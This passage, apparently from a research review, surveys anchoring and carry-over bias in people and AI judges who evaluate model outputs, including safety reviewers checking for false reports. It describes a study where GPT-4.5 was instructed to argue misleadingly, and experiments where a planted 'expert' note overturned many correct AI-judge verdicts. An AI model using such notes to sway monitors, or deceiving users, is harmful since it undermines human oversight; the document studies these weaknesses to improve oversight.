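Reviewers who saw the rejection notice scored the same papers 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). They marked down quality most and originality least, and were just as confident as the other reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues paired reviews of the same paper written with and without the notice. The review written with the notice was more favourable in 42% of pairs, counting ties as half, which corresponds to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.3. They also report a more conservative figure of 0.17, which they calculated by dividing the 0.78-point difference by the largest standard deviation the scale allows.

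An effect of this size can matter when decisions depend on a threshold. At one conference, papers with an average score of 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers with 2.33. A single reviewer can create that gap in average scores by taking off one point. Stelmakh and colleagues note that the accepted papers may also have been better in ways the scores did not reflect.

Because the notice was assigned at random, the lower scores were a carry-over bias, even though the reviewers had good reason to expect a rejected paper to be worse than average. Stelmakh and colleagues don't say whether conferences should want reviewers to react this way. As with the forensic examiner, that depends on whether someone will later combine the review with the earlier rejection.

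The participants were also competing for places as reviewers at a real conference, and 52 of them got one. This gave them a reason to work hard, but perhaps also to appear strict. Stelmakh and colleagues warn against applying the result to senior reviewers. The crowd workers who carry out some safety evaluations may resemble these novices more than a company's own staff do.

More experienced people can also change their scores to match someone else's. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment by Teplitskiy and others in which medical school faculty scored real grant applications and then saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. The experimenters had made these scores up, randomly setting them higher or lower than the participant's own. Forty-seven percent of participants changed their score, almost always towards the fake ones. But grant reviewers generally aim for a consensus,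 so some may have changed the number without changing their opinion of the application.

### Revising a score after a correction

Neither of those experiments tested whether people revise their own earlier verdict when the work improves. Authors often complain that conference reviewers hardly change their scores after reading a reply. At NeurIPS 2016, fewer than 10% of reviews changed score after the authors responded. The reviewers may have been anchored to their first scores, or the replies may have been unconvincing.

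Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, designed a randomised trial to separate these explanations. They recruited 108 computer scientists who had a PhD or were working towards one, and asked each to review the same invented paper during a half-hour video call. The paper presented its main result in an animated graph. The control group saw the working animation, which showed the paper's method improving a score from 2.21 to 2.63. The other group saw only a frozen frame, in which the score rose from 2.21 to 2.23.

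After the second group had submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover that the animation had failed to load. The reviewers refreshed the page, saw the stronger result and could revise their scores. Because the fault seemed technical, they had no reason to penalise the authors. They had now seen everything the control group had seen, so any remaining difference between the groups' scores would be evidence of anchoring. A cover story about the use of animation in papers hid the experiment's real purpose, and no participant guessed it.

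| Average score | Before the correction | After the correction | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The "evaluation" score measured how well the paper's evidence supported its conclusions, which was what the broken graph affected. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the revised scores and the control group's on either measure. On average, reviewers' revisions closed about three quarters of the gap with the control group in the overall score and went past the control group in the evaluation score. Only 15 of the 54 reviewers in the corrected group changed their overall score, so a low rate of revision doesn't by itself prove anchoring.

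This is the best-controlled test of whether people can update their own verdicts, and it deserves more weight than the many complaints about stubborn reviewers. How much anchoring it rules out is a separate question. According to the appendix of *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), the preprint of the same study, the plan was to detect a difference of 0.25 points in the overall score. The scores turned out to be more scattered than expected, with variances of 2.53 and 2.00 rather than 1.53. With 54 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

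$$\sqrt{\frac{2.53}{54} + \frac{2.00}{54}} \approx 0.29$$

A one-sided test at the usual 5% level had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points, or about 2.5 times the standard error. But the broken graph had lowered the overall score by only 0.52 points. If anchoring had been complete, with every reviewer keeping their first scores, exactly that difference from the control group would have remained, and the trial would have had little better than an even chance of detecting it. The difference between the first scores and the control group's just missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.058).

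The evaluation score is more informative. The broken graph made a clear difference to it at first (p = 0.01), but that difference had disappeared after the correction. In random pairs of one reviewer from each group, the control reviewer gave the higher score 64% of the time before the correction and 49% afterwards, again counting ties as half. The 95% interval around the 49% is 38% to 59%. This excludes the 64% expected if reviewers had anchored completely, but not the 57% or so expected if they had made only half the correction they should have.

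An effect too small for this trial to detect could still matter. If reviewers made only half of the necessary correction to the overall score, their scores would be 0.26 points too low on average, as if about one reviewer in four had scored one point too low. The trial had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of that size. In a revision loop with an AI model, such an effect would make some repaired outputs fail their second review because of faults that were no longer there.

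Liu and colleagues also looked at reviewers who had little confidence in their own judgement. The 13 in the corrected group averaged 5.62 after revising, compared with 6.15 for the 13 in the control group, while confident reviewers averaged 6.00 in both. This might mean unsure people anchor more, but the groups were tiny, and Liu and colleagues present the comparison only as an idea for future work.

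The trial made updating fairly easy. The reviewers' first scores were reasonable given the graph they saw, so they could change them without admitting a mistake. No colleagues were watching, and the correction came within minutes. A reviewer who has publicly called a model deceptive, and then receives evidence that it was confused, has much more reason to defend the first judgement. But the correction may have meant little to some participants in the trial, because they couldn't tell whether even the stronger result was impressive. The trial also used only one paper, so anchoring could be stronger or weaker with other material.

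### Ratings that drift over a long series

People's standards may also change as they judge more cases, even if no particular earlier case influences them. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* found that judges on a televised dance competition gave higher scores over 20 seasons, and that university professors gave higher grades when they taught the same course again. Better dancing and teaching could explain these increases, but ratings also rose in an experiment where people rated short stories over two weeks. The stories were in random order, so their quality can't explain the rise. Judging became easier with practice, and the analysis suggests that people took this ease as a sign of quality.

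*Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) proposes instead that judges avoid extreme ratings early in a series to save them for better or worse cases that may follow. In one experiment it describes, gymnastics judges rated a single performance as bad, average or good. Of those who expected to rate only that performance, 57% chose "bad" or "good", compared with 25% of those who expected to rate eight. Both groups were making their first judgement, so no earlier performance could have influenced their ratings.

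Under this account, good work gets better ratings later in the series and bad work gets worse ones. When students and professors graded videotaped oral exams, poor performances received an F 22% of the time if they came first and 31% of the time if they came fifth. Good performances never received an A if they came first, but received one 11.5% of the time if they came fifth. The 16 professors' grades shifted in much the same way as the 85 students' grades.

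The two accounts make the same prediction for good work but opposite predictions for bad work, which is the main concern of a safety review. If judging becomes easier, a serious misreport will get a milder rating as the fortieth transcript than as the first. If reviewers avoid extreme ratings at first, it will get a harsher one. Either way, a company that uses the same reviewers for a whole series of checkpoints could mistake a change in the reviewers for a change in the model.

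The moral repetition effect also predicts milder ratings of bad behaviour. In Effron's experiments, people also thought that a misdeed deserved less punishment if they had read about it before, and the results suggest that a weaker emotional reaction is part of the reason. The effect is small. In one online experiment with 1,003 participants, the average rating of how unethical a wrongdoing was fell from 70.5 for new descriptions to 68.7 for repeated ones, a drop of less than 3%. A shift of that size would rarely change a verdict on a single transcript. Pillai and colleagues sent headlines to 607 people's phones and found that the effect can last for days.

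Participants in these experiments reread the same description of a misdeed and weren't asked to apply a written standard. A reviewer usually reads about different misdeeds of a similar kind, and may have a scoring guide that ties each rating to what the model did. With such a guide, a fading emotional reaction should affect the ratings less, although these experiments didn't test that.

### What decides the direction

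Awareness of the earlier exposure seems to affect the direction of the bias. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, 83 students completed a supposedly separate task that brought relevant character traits to mind, then judged a person whose behaviour had both good and bad sides. Students reminded of the earlier task showed contrast, and the others showed assimilation. The paper suggests that people who notice an influence try to correct for it, in which case those who showed contrast must have corrected too much.

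This fits the lecture and gymnastics results fairly well. People who had just watched two poor lectures were almost certainly aware of them, and they showed contrast. The gymnastics judges mistook 48% of the changed clips for exact repeats, so they often didn't know there was anything to correct for, and they showed assimilation. But the rejection notice in Stelmakh and colleagues' experiment was clearly visible and still lowered scores. The reviewers probably saw it as evidence about the paper rather than as a distraction, so they had no reason to resist it. A flag from an AI monitor is likely to work the same way.

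Whether the judge is looking for similarities or differences may also matter. In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments* (Haar, 2004), people graded two students in turn after an unrelated task that made them focus on either similarities or differences. Focusing on similarities made assimilation more likely and focusing on differences made contrast more likely, but assimilation was the stronger tendency overall. In later experiments, participants also asked harder questions when they expected a student to do well, so an early impression could shape the evidence itself. They did this less towards the end of the exam, as they saw the student's answers.

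Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, applied the same idea to consecutive gymnasts. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, researchers could produce assimilation or contrast by telling participants that two gymnasts had the same nationality or different ones. Without such a prompt, it is hard to predict which comparison people will make. Olympic gymnastics scores had shown assimilation, but *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* found contrast at the 2012 and 2016 Games. Contrast is also common when the performers are clearly different people. Yeates, Cardell and colleagues, in *Relatively speaking*, found it in clinicians who assessed junior doctors, and *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* found it in real admission and hiring interviews, where a strong candidate hurt the next one's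 chances.

The lecture experiments show that judging the same performer twice does not reliably lead to assimilation, so similarity is not the only factor. The large differences in quality between the lectures may have drawn more attention than the fact that the same person gave them all. For AI models, this suggests, though none of these experiments tested it, that a reviewer who thinks of a checkpoint as a minor update may assimilate, while one who has heard that it fixes an old problem may look for differences and exaggerate them.

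Sometimes there is little or no effect. *Effects of past performance and direction of change on bias* describes two laboratory studies in which people rated college instructors from written comments and generally didn't show the bias the researcher had predicted. In Bravo and Kravitz's experiment, what came before didn't affect ratings of clearly poor performances. Liu and colleagues' reviewers received an obvious correction and had no mistake of their own to defend. Clear evidence and low personal stakes probably both reduce the bias, but no experiment has varied them together.

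Timing may be the easiest of these conditions for a company to control. In the opening example, the reviewer reads the ambiguous transcript weeks after the false report, with only a memory of the first case. The gymnastics and delayed-rating experiments suggest that this favours assimilation. The lecture experiments suggest that if the reviewer read the two transcripts one after the other, the blatant falsehood could instead make the ambiguous statement look harmless.

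## Experiments on people who review AI outputs

The closest experiments with AI systems tested students and online workers on quiz questions, blurred photographs and emissions tables, not safety staff on transcripts. But like reviewers, the participants had to decide whether to accept output from a machine whose earlier mistakes they had encountered. Those mistakes changed their later judgements mainly when they could tell that the machine had been wrong.

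### First impressions of a system

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) gave 110 students a program that recognises activities in cooking videos. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff were following rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The program recognised some ingredients well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapple. About half of the students started with four rules that exposed its weaknesses, and the rest started with four that showed its strengths. By the end, everyone had checked the same rules.

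Students who saw the program's strengths first made more mistakes than those who saw its weaknesses first, with a difference equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.5. Nourani and colleagues think that the students who saw the strengths first relied on the program too much. Those who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how well the program recognised the things it was good at. Explanations of the program's answers didn't remove either effect. A bad first impression might therefore make a reviewer better at catching individual faults but worse at reporting how reliable a model is. However, the count of mistakes covers the whole session, so it doesn't isolate the judgements that students made after forming a first impression.

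An earlier experiment, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020), found that people who knew the subject continued to trust the system less after a bad first impression, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more of the system. If this is true of safety reviewers, expertise could make their first impressions harder to change.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured how long a run of errors damages users' trust in an AI. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether it was. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know the answers and had to rely mainly on the stated confidence. For one group, the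 11th to 15th answers were all wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 70%. After that, the AI was as reliable as the control group's.

| | Average bet, up to question 40 | Bets won, up to question 40 | Average bet, last 20 questions | Bets won, last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confident errors | 6.6 cents | 92% | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| Five confident errors | 5.4 cents | 86% | 5.3 cents | 90% |

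By the last 20 questions, people who had seen the errors were almost as good as the control group at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they still bet about a fifth less. One confident error lowered bets by half a cent, which was not statistically significant. Correct answers given with low confidence also reduced trust, though by less.

The participants' caution was reasonable, because nobody told them that the fault had ended. A reviewer is in the same position if they remember an old checkpoint's false reports and don't know whether retraining has fixed the problem. The experiment shows that people can stay suspicious for dozens of cases after a fault ends, even when they receive immediate feedback on every case.

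People may need feedback of that kind to become suspicious at all. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 undergraduates discuss five science and logic questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the participant and was right for about half of the participants in each group, so its record did not predict whether it was right this time.

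In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 95% of participants if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half of the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. A good record made people too trusting. Of the 24 participants who had met the reliable version and then heard it argue for a false answer, 23 accepted that answer. A bad record only partly protected people, since they still switched more often than the roughly 40% that Jones and colleagues would expect by chance. Participants had felt unsure about the last question, which probably made them easier to persuade.

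When Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment without telling participants the correct answers, the advantage of a good record disappeared. Overall, participants who received feedback accepted advice from reliable assistants 67% of the time and from unreliable ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Participants without feedback had read four conversations full of false arguments, on questions where they had started out confident, but apparently didn't learn from them that the assistant was unreliable.

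This matters for safety reviews because reviewers don't always find out whether a verdict was correct. A reviewer who accepts twenty false reports won't become suspicious of the model and may come to trust it more. Feedback also doesn't explain why a model was wrong. Participants in the first experiment who had used the unreliable assistant noticed that it was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a 7-point scale), although the model had instructions to mislead them.

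In a much larger experiment, early errors made no meaningful difference to how people handled later AI outputs. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person checked ten figures, of which the first three were randomly chosen to be all correct or all wrong. Those who started with three errors rejected slightly more correct figures among the other seven, but Beck and colleagues think this could be chance.

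Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either already had firm beliefs about AI or judged each figure afresh. The results of Jones and colleagues point to another explanation. Beck and colleagues describe no feedback between tables, and participants handled only about two thirds of the later figures correctly. Many may therefore not have noticed that the first three were wrong. If so, the experiment shows only that unnoticed errors don't bias people, and leaves open whether noticed errors do.

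### When people hear that the model has changed

The experiment in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) is the most similar to a review of successive checkpoints. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs with a box where a model had supposedly found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. They could usually see the face themselves, so they could tell when the model was wrong without being told.

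In the first of two experiments, 359 people judged 40 photographs in one session. The model placed 60% of the boxes correctly for everyone, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for some people and fell from 80% to 40% for others. The order made a clear difference only when the photograph was difficult and the model's box was wrong. In those cases, people's final boxes overlapped with the model's by 19% if most of its errors had come early, and by 24% if they had come late or at a steady rate. This is a small assimilation effect, in which people who had seen more errors at the start relied on the model less when they were unsure. Their ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness didn't differ from other people's, so the effect would not have shown up in a questionnaire.

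In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions. In the first, the model placed 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes correctly, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the program supposedly updated the model with users' feedback. In the second session, everyone judged the same 40 photographs. The overlap with the model's boxes was 63% for people who had seen the worst model, 62% for the middle group and 61% for those who had seen the best. Trust was also nearly identical across the groups. With almost 120 people in each group, assimilation of more than about two percentage points is unlikely. The difference in how accurately the groups corrected wrong boxes was statistically significant, but only about two points.

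Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated. This would help AI companies, whose reviewers normally know that they are looking at a new checkpoint. However, every participant in the second experiment heard about the update, so carry-over might have been just as small without the announcement, especially as the effect within a single session was already small. Finding a face also leaves less room for interpretation than deciding whether a model's claim was dishonest. Pesenti and colleagues built on an earlier experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, which also found no effect of order on trust across several sessions.

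### Believing that a model is usually right

Reviewers may also have a general belief about a model that doesn't come from reading its outputs. *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied how people judge a model's answers when they know it is right most of the time. Scalable oversight means methods that let people check the work of models more capable than they are. The study did not test the effect of seeing the model's earlier outputs. Everyone in the main study received the same description of the model, so there was no comparison group with a different belief.

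In the main study, 106 British freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48, and revised their estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and estimated again. Half of the participants also received a list of six points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

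Participants who received the list did no better than those who didn't, answering 73% of the questions correctly compared with 74%. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have given a score of 75%. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts later judged that only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Ten people who did their research without seeing GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%, although their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

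More worryingly, research also made participants more confident, on average, in GPT-4's answers to the 12 questions it got wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote that they had no choice but to lean towards its answer, because it was right more often than not.

It is reasonable to become somewhat more confident in an answer after finding no contradiction. Suppose an answer is 75% likely to be right, and research uncovers a contradiction for half of wrong answers and a tenth of right ones. Finding no contradiction should then raise the probability to 84%, and finding one should lower it to 38%. Averaged over all the wrong answers, a careful researcher's confidence would therefore fall from 75% to 61%. The participants' confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they must have given too much weight to supporting evidence, missed contradictions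 they should have found, or met misleading evidence. The last explanation is hard to rule out because there were only 12 wrong answers, all in specialist subjects. Recchia and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias. Research did help somewhat, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

Recchia and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with 192 online workers, described in the extended version of their paper (2025). Each participant discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, whose initial guess was wrong on one of them. Half of the participants first read a short argument for each of the two answers, a form of the "consider the opposite" safeguard. This made them defer less to the model. The odds they gave to its guess rose about threefold during the conversation, compared with fivefold for the other participants.

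Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy (73% with the arguments, 69% without), but it did improve accuracy on the questions where the model's guess was wrong. This is the result that matters most for oversight, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and the main study's list of points to investigate produced no similar benefit. Participants who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall. Deferring to a model that is right three quarters of the time is a fairly good strategy unless its errors matter.

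Even with the arguments, people struggled to catch GPT-3.5's errors. Across both groups, they reached the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where its initial guess was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from different replies. A model that consistently defended a false answer would be harder to catch this way.

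Reviewers' accuracy can also vary with their general attitude towards AI. A week before Beck and colleagues' experiment, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity did, and the relationship remained after Beck and colleagues controlled for these and for time spent on the task. They point out that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, and so may miss errors when they evaluate systems.

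This doesn't mean that companies should hire only sceptics, because sceptical participants also rejected more correct figures. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which favours people who reject a lot. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 35% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 25%. The sceptic is more accurate on Beck and colleagues' mix of figures, by 71% to 66%. But if only one figure in ten is wrong, the enthusiast is more accurate, by 74% to 66%. False reports are much rarer than that in ordinary use of a model, so a sceptic's additional catches could come with many false accusations. Beck and colleagues also didn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics, such as greater care, may explain their results.

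### Correcting a machine's draft

People who label text for AI training and evaluation often start from a machine's draft and correct it. The draft can anchor their judgement, as a monitor's severity score at the top of a transcript can. Berzak, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) with five MIT students who had months of training in labelling the grammar of sentences. For each of 360 sentences, one student corrected a draft by another student, and two others each corrected a draft by a different parser, a program that labels grammar automatically. The students didn't know who or what had produced the drafts.

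The corrected versions stayed close to the drafts. When Berzak and colleagues scored the first parser against the labels that had started from a student's draft, it got 82.3% of words right. Against the corrected version of its own draft, its score rose to 89.2%. The second parser's score rose from 82.1% to 87.9%. The two parsers were about equally good, but whichever one had supplied the draft looked clearly better. An AI company would similarly overestimate an AI judge's accuracy if it measured how often reviewers approved the judge's draft verdicts.

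The anchoring also made the labels worse. A fifth student compared the versions without knowing their origin, and usually preferred the one based on a student's draft. The preference was strongest, at 74% to 85%, where a reviewer had approved a label that only one of the parsers had produced. The student had little or no preference where both parsers had agreed. Drafts by students probably anchored their reviewers too, so the experiment may underestimate the effect of seeing any draft.

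Some of this may be due to effort rather than belief, because approving a label took less typing than replacing it. Beck and colleagues tested this by making half of their participants enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those participants rejected fewer figures, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. A reviewer who must write a justification for overruling a monitor, but not for agreeing with it, has a similar reason to agree. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group only decide whether the AI is right and another supply the corrections.

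Shared drafts can also cause correlated errors, because two people who correct the same draft may both leave the same mistake in place.

Earlier items in a batch can also influence labellers. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work that found that the order of items changes the labels people give them, but they couldn't test this because their software didn't record the order. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) asked two people to rescore 250 texts for subjectivity from 0 to 100, four months after first scoring them. One of the scorers suspected a contrast effect. After several subjective texts in a row, they felt they had begun to look for signs of objectivity, and so may have rated the next text as more objective than they would have otherwise.

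This is only one person's impression, but the two sets of scores show how much a judgement can change when the text stays the same. The correlation between first and second scores was only 0.58 for one person and 0.42 for the other. Both people recognised some of the texts, but neither remembered their earlier scores, so they weren't trying to repeat or change them. The labellers had originally disagreed strongly on most of the 250 texts, so scores for typical texts would probably have been more stable. Even so, if a reviewer changes their mind about a transcript after several months, a company shouldn't assume that new evidence or bias was responsible, because some of the change may be noise.

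### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments tested safety reviewers, or red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults), on a model they already knew. Recchia and colleagues note that few experiments have studied any cognitive bias in scalable oversight. But the studies of students and online workers suggest how to design a better test.

The experimenters would randomly assign reviewers to three groups. Two groups would each read 20 transcripts from an earlier checkpoint, one seeing many false reports and the other almost none. The third, a control group, would read transcripts from an unrelated model. All the reviewers would then judge the same 40 transcripts from the next checkpoint, half of which would contain a false report. The experimenters would need logs that show which reports were false. They would also need to include difficult cases, since Pesenti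 and colleagues found an effect only on those.

Experimenters should tell reviewers in advance that half of the new transcripts contain a false report. Otherwise, reviewers who had seen a dishonest checkpoint would have reason to expect more dishonesty, and the experiment couldn't distinguish bias from sensible caution. If those reviewers still made more false accusations than the control group, that would be assimilation, and if they missed more false reports, that would be contrast.

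Two variations would address questions the existing studies leave open. Half of each group could hear that the company had retrained the model to stop false reports, which would test whether reviewers then set aside the expectations they had formed from its earlier behaviour. Separately, half could write a verdict on every earlier transcript while the rest only read them, which would test whether having a verdict to defend makes the bias worse. The experimenters should tell all reviewers which earlier reports were false, because the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that a model's record may otherwise have no effect.

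The experiment would need about 26 reviewers in each of the three basic groups, or 78 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong accusations from 10% of honest transcripts, the assumed rate for unexposed reviewers, to 20%. This assumes that each reviewer judges 20 honest transcripts and that individual reviewers' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Testing the two variations properly would take more reviewers. Even 78 might be more than one company can spare, but several companies could run the same experiment and combine their results.

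## Experiments on AI judges told of an earlier verdict

Two large experiments in 2026 measured how AI judges change their assessments when told of an earlier verdict. The judges in one experiment could only read and score a text, while those in the other had tools to check the work themselves. False or random verdicts changed many judgements in both experiments, although some models hardly reacted.

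### A failing score from an earlier round

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) imitated a revision loop, in which a judge scores successive drafts of the same work. They asked GPT-5.2 to write 20 competent but not exceptional texts, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models then scored the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

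Each judge saw each text under three conditions. In the first, the text came with no history. In the second, a line described it as a revision. In the third, the prompt also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was a random number between 0 and 3.99 and therefore always a fail. The text never changed, so an independent judge would have given it the same average score in all three conditions. There were about 185,000 valid responses across the three conditions, and the table compares the third with the first.

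| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
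| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 | +4.2 |

The last two changes in pass rate could easily be due to chance. But for Claude and GPT-4.1, the effect is large enough to matter in a real revision loop, where many acceptable drafts would fail only because a previous one had. Claude's interval is wide because there were only 20 texts and the effect varied a lot between them, so more calls wouldn't have narrowed it much.

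The shift also varied by type of text, averaging only −0.05 for code review, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 for the other three types. Scores fell even when they started further from 5 and had more room to rise. Among the 60 combinations of judge and text that averaged between 3 and 4.5 without any history, 50 fell, and the average change was −0.23.

Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score one piece of creative writing. It scored the text 5.0 with no history, 4.8 when the text was presented as a revision, and 4.36 when an earlier score was given. Whether that earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, although under ordinary anchoring a 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 would. GPT-4.1 may have reacted to being told that the text had failed before, much as Stelmakh and colleagues' human reviewers reacted to a rejection notice that gave no score.

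However, Kapetanovic and colleagues chose that text because the effect on it was strong, and only the smallest of three Llama models showed a similar, weaker pattern. On a summarisation task about relativity, GPT-4.1's new score rose by 0.27 points for each point added to the earlier one, as anchoring would predict. An older experiment also suggests that the value of the score can matter. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) showed judges a reference answer with a score attached. When that score was between 1 and 4, several of the judges tended to give similar scores to the answer they were judging. A reference answer with full marks influenced their scores much less and made the judges more accurate. The reference answers also differed in quality, so the attached scores may not fully explain these results.

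In the main experiment, the prompt with an earlier score also had an attempt number and a different layout, so the score may not have caused the whole drop. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this and say that separating the causes would take a matched prompt with an irrelevant number in it. They also never tried an earlier score above the pass mark, so their results don't show whether a good score would make a judge more lenient, which is the more dangerous error in a safety review.

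### Messages that came with a wrong label

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a company's compliance system. People had sorted the messages into three classes, one of them for prohibited content. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had classified 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

When GPT-4.1 reviewed the 222 errors with no history, it corrected 48 of them (21.6%). It corrected 51 when the prompt described the task as a revision, but only 25 (11.3%) when the prompt also included the wrong label. Mentioning a revision did not by itself reduce corrections, so the label is the most likely cause of the drop, although the prompts again differed in other ways.

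GPT-4.1 repeated the older model's exact mistake on 181 of the 222 messages when it saw the label and on 146 when it didn't, so most of the shared errors didn't depend on seeing the label.

For the 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly, Kapetanovic and colleagues picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these messages correctly with no history. With the wrong label in the prompt, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167, or 10% (95% interval 6% to 15%). Its accuracy on all 219 fell from 76% to 68%.

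All the labels in these tests were wrong, whereas in the real system about half would have been right. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was right about 215 of the 441 messages, almost the same as the older model's 219. A judge that is no more accurate than its predecessor has good reason to take the predecessor's opinion seriously. Showing the real labels might also have helped with the 52 messages that the older model got right and GPT-4.1 got wrong, but the experiment didn't test this. It shows how a wrong verdict affects accuracy, but it doesn't establish whether a company would lose accuracy overall by passing verdicts on.

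### Judges that could check the work

A judge that can only read a text has little evidence for checking an earlier score. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges resist a false verdict better when they can gather their own evidence. AI agents had reorganised files, edited databases, fixed software bugs, carried out tasks in a computer terminal and answered research questions. The judges received the full transcript of each attempt and tools to inspect the result, for example by running code or querying the database, and decided whether the agent had completed its task.

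This is fairly close to the opening example, in which a reviewer has to check whether a model did what it reported. But the judges didn't have to decide whether an agent had been dishonest, which is often harder to establish than whether it succeeded.

Each judge first assessed an attempt three times with no note, and Brown and colleagues took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed it three more times with a note that contradicted this verdict. If the judge had passed the work, the note stated that a domain expert had already reviewed the transcript and confidently found some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed the work, the expert had supposedly found that it met them all. Automatic checks supplied the correct answer. The harmful flip rate is the share of the judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong with the note:

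$$\text{harmful flip rate} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts that became wrong}}{\text{all verdicts that were correct without the note}}$$

The table adds up the results for all five sets of tasks, about 980 attempts per judge.

| Judge | Accuracy without note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with contradicting note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62% |
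| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 63% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without a note, but also the most easily swayed by one. Brown and colleagues' headline figure is that a note overturns up to 40% of correct verdicts, which is roughly Opus 4.7's overall rate. Rates for individual combinations of judge and task ranged from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 on software bugs to 77% for Qwen3-235B on databases, though the 77% is based on only 47 verdicts.

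Sonnet 4.6 probably looks more resistant to the note than it is. It was judging its own bug fixes and terminal work, and Brown and colleagues suspect that it favoured them. On the other three sets of tasks, the note overturned 21% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Opus 4.7.

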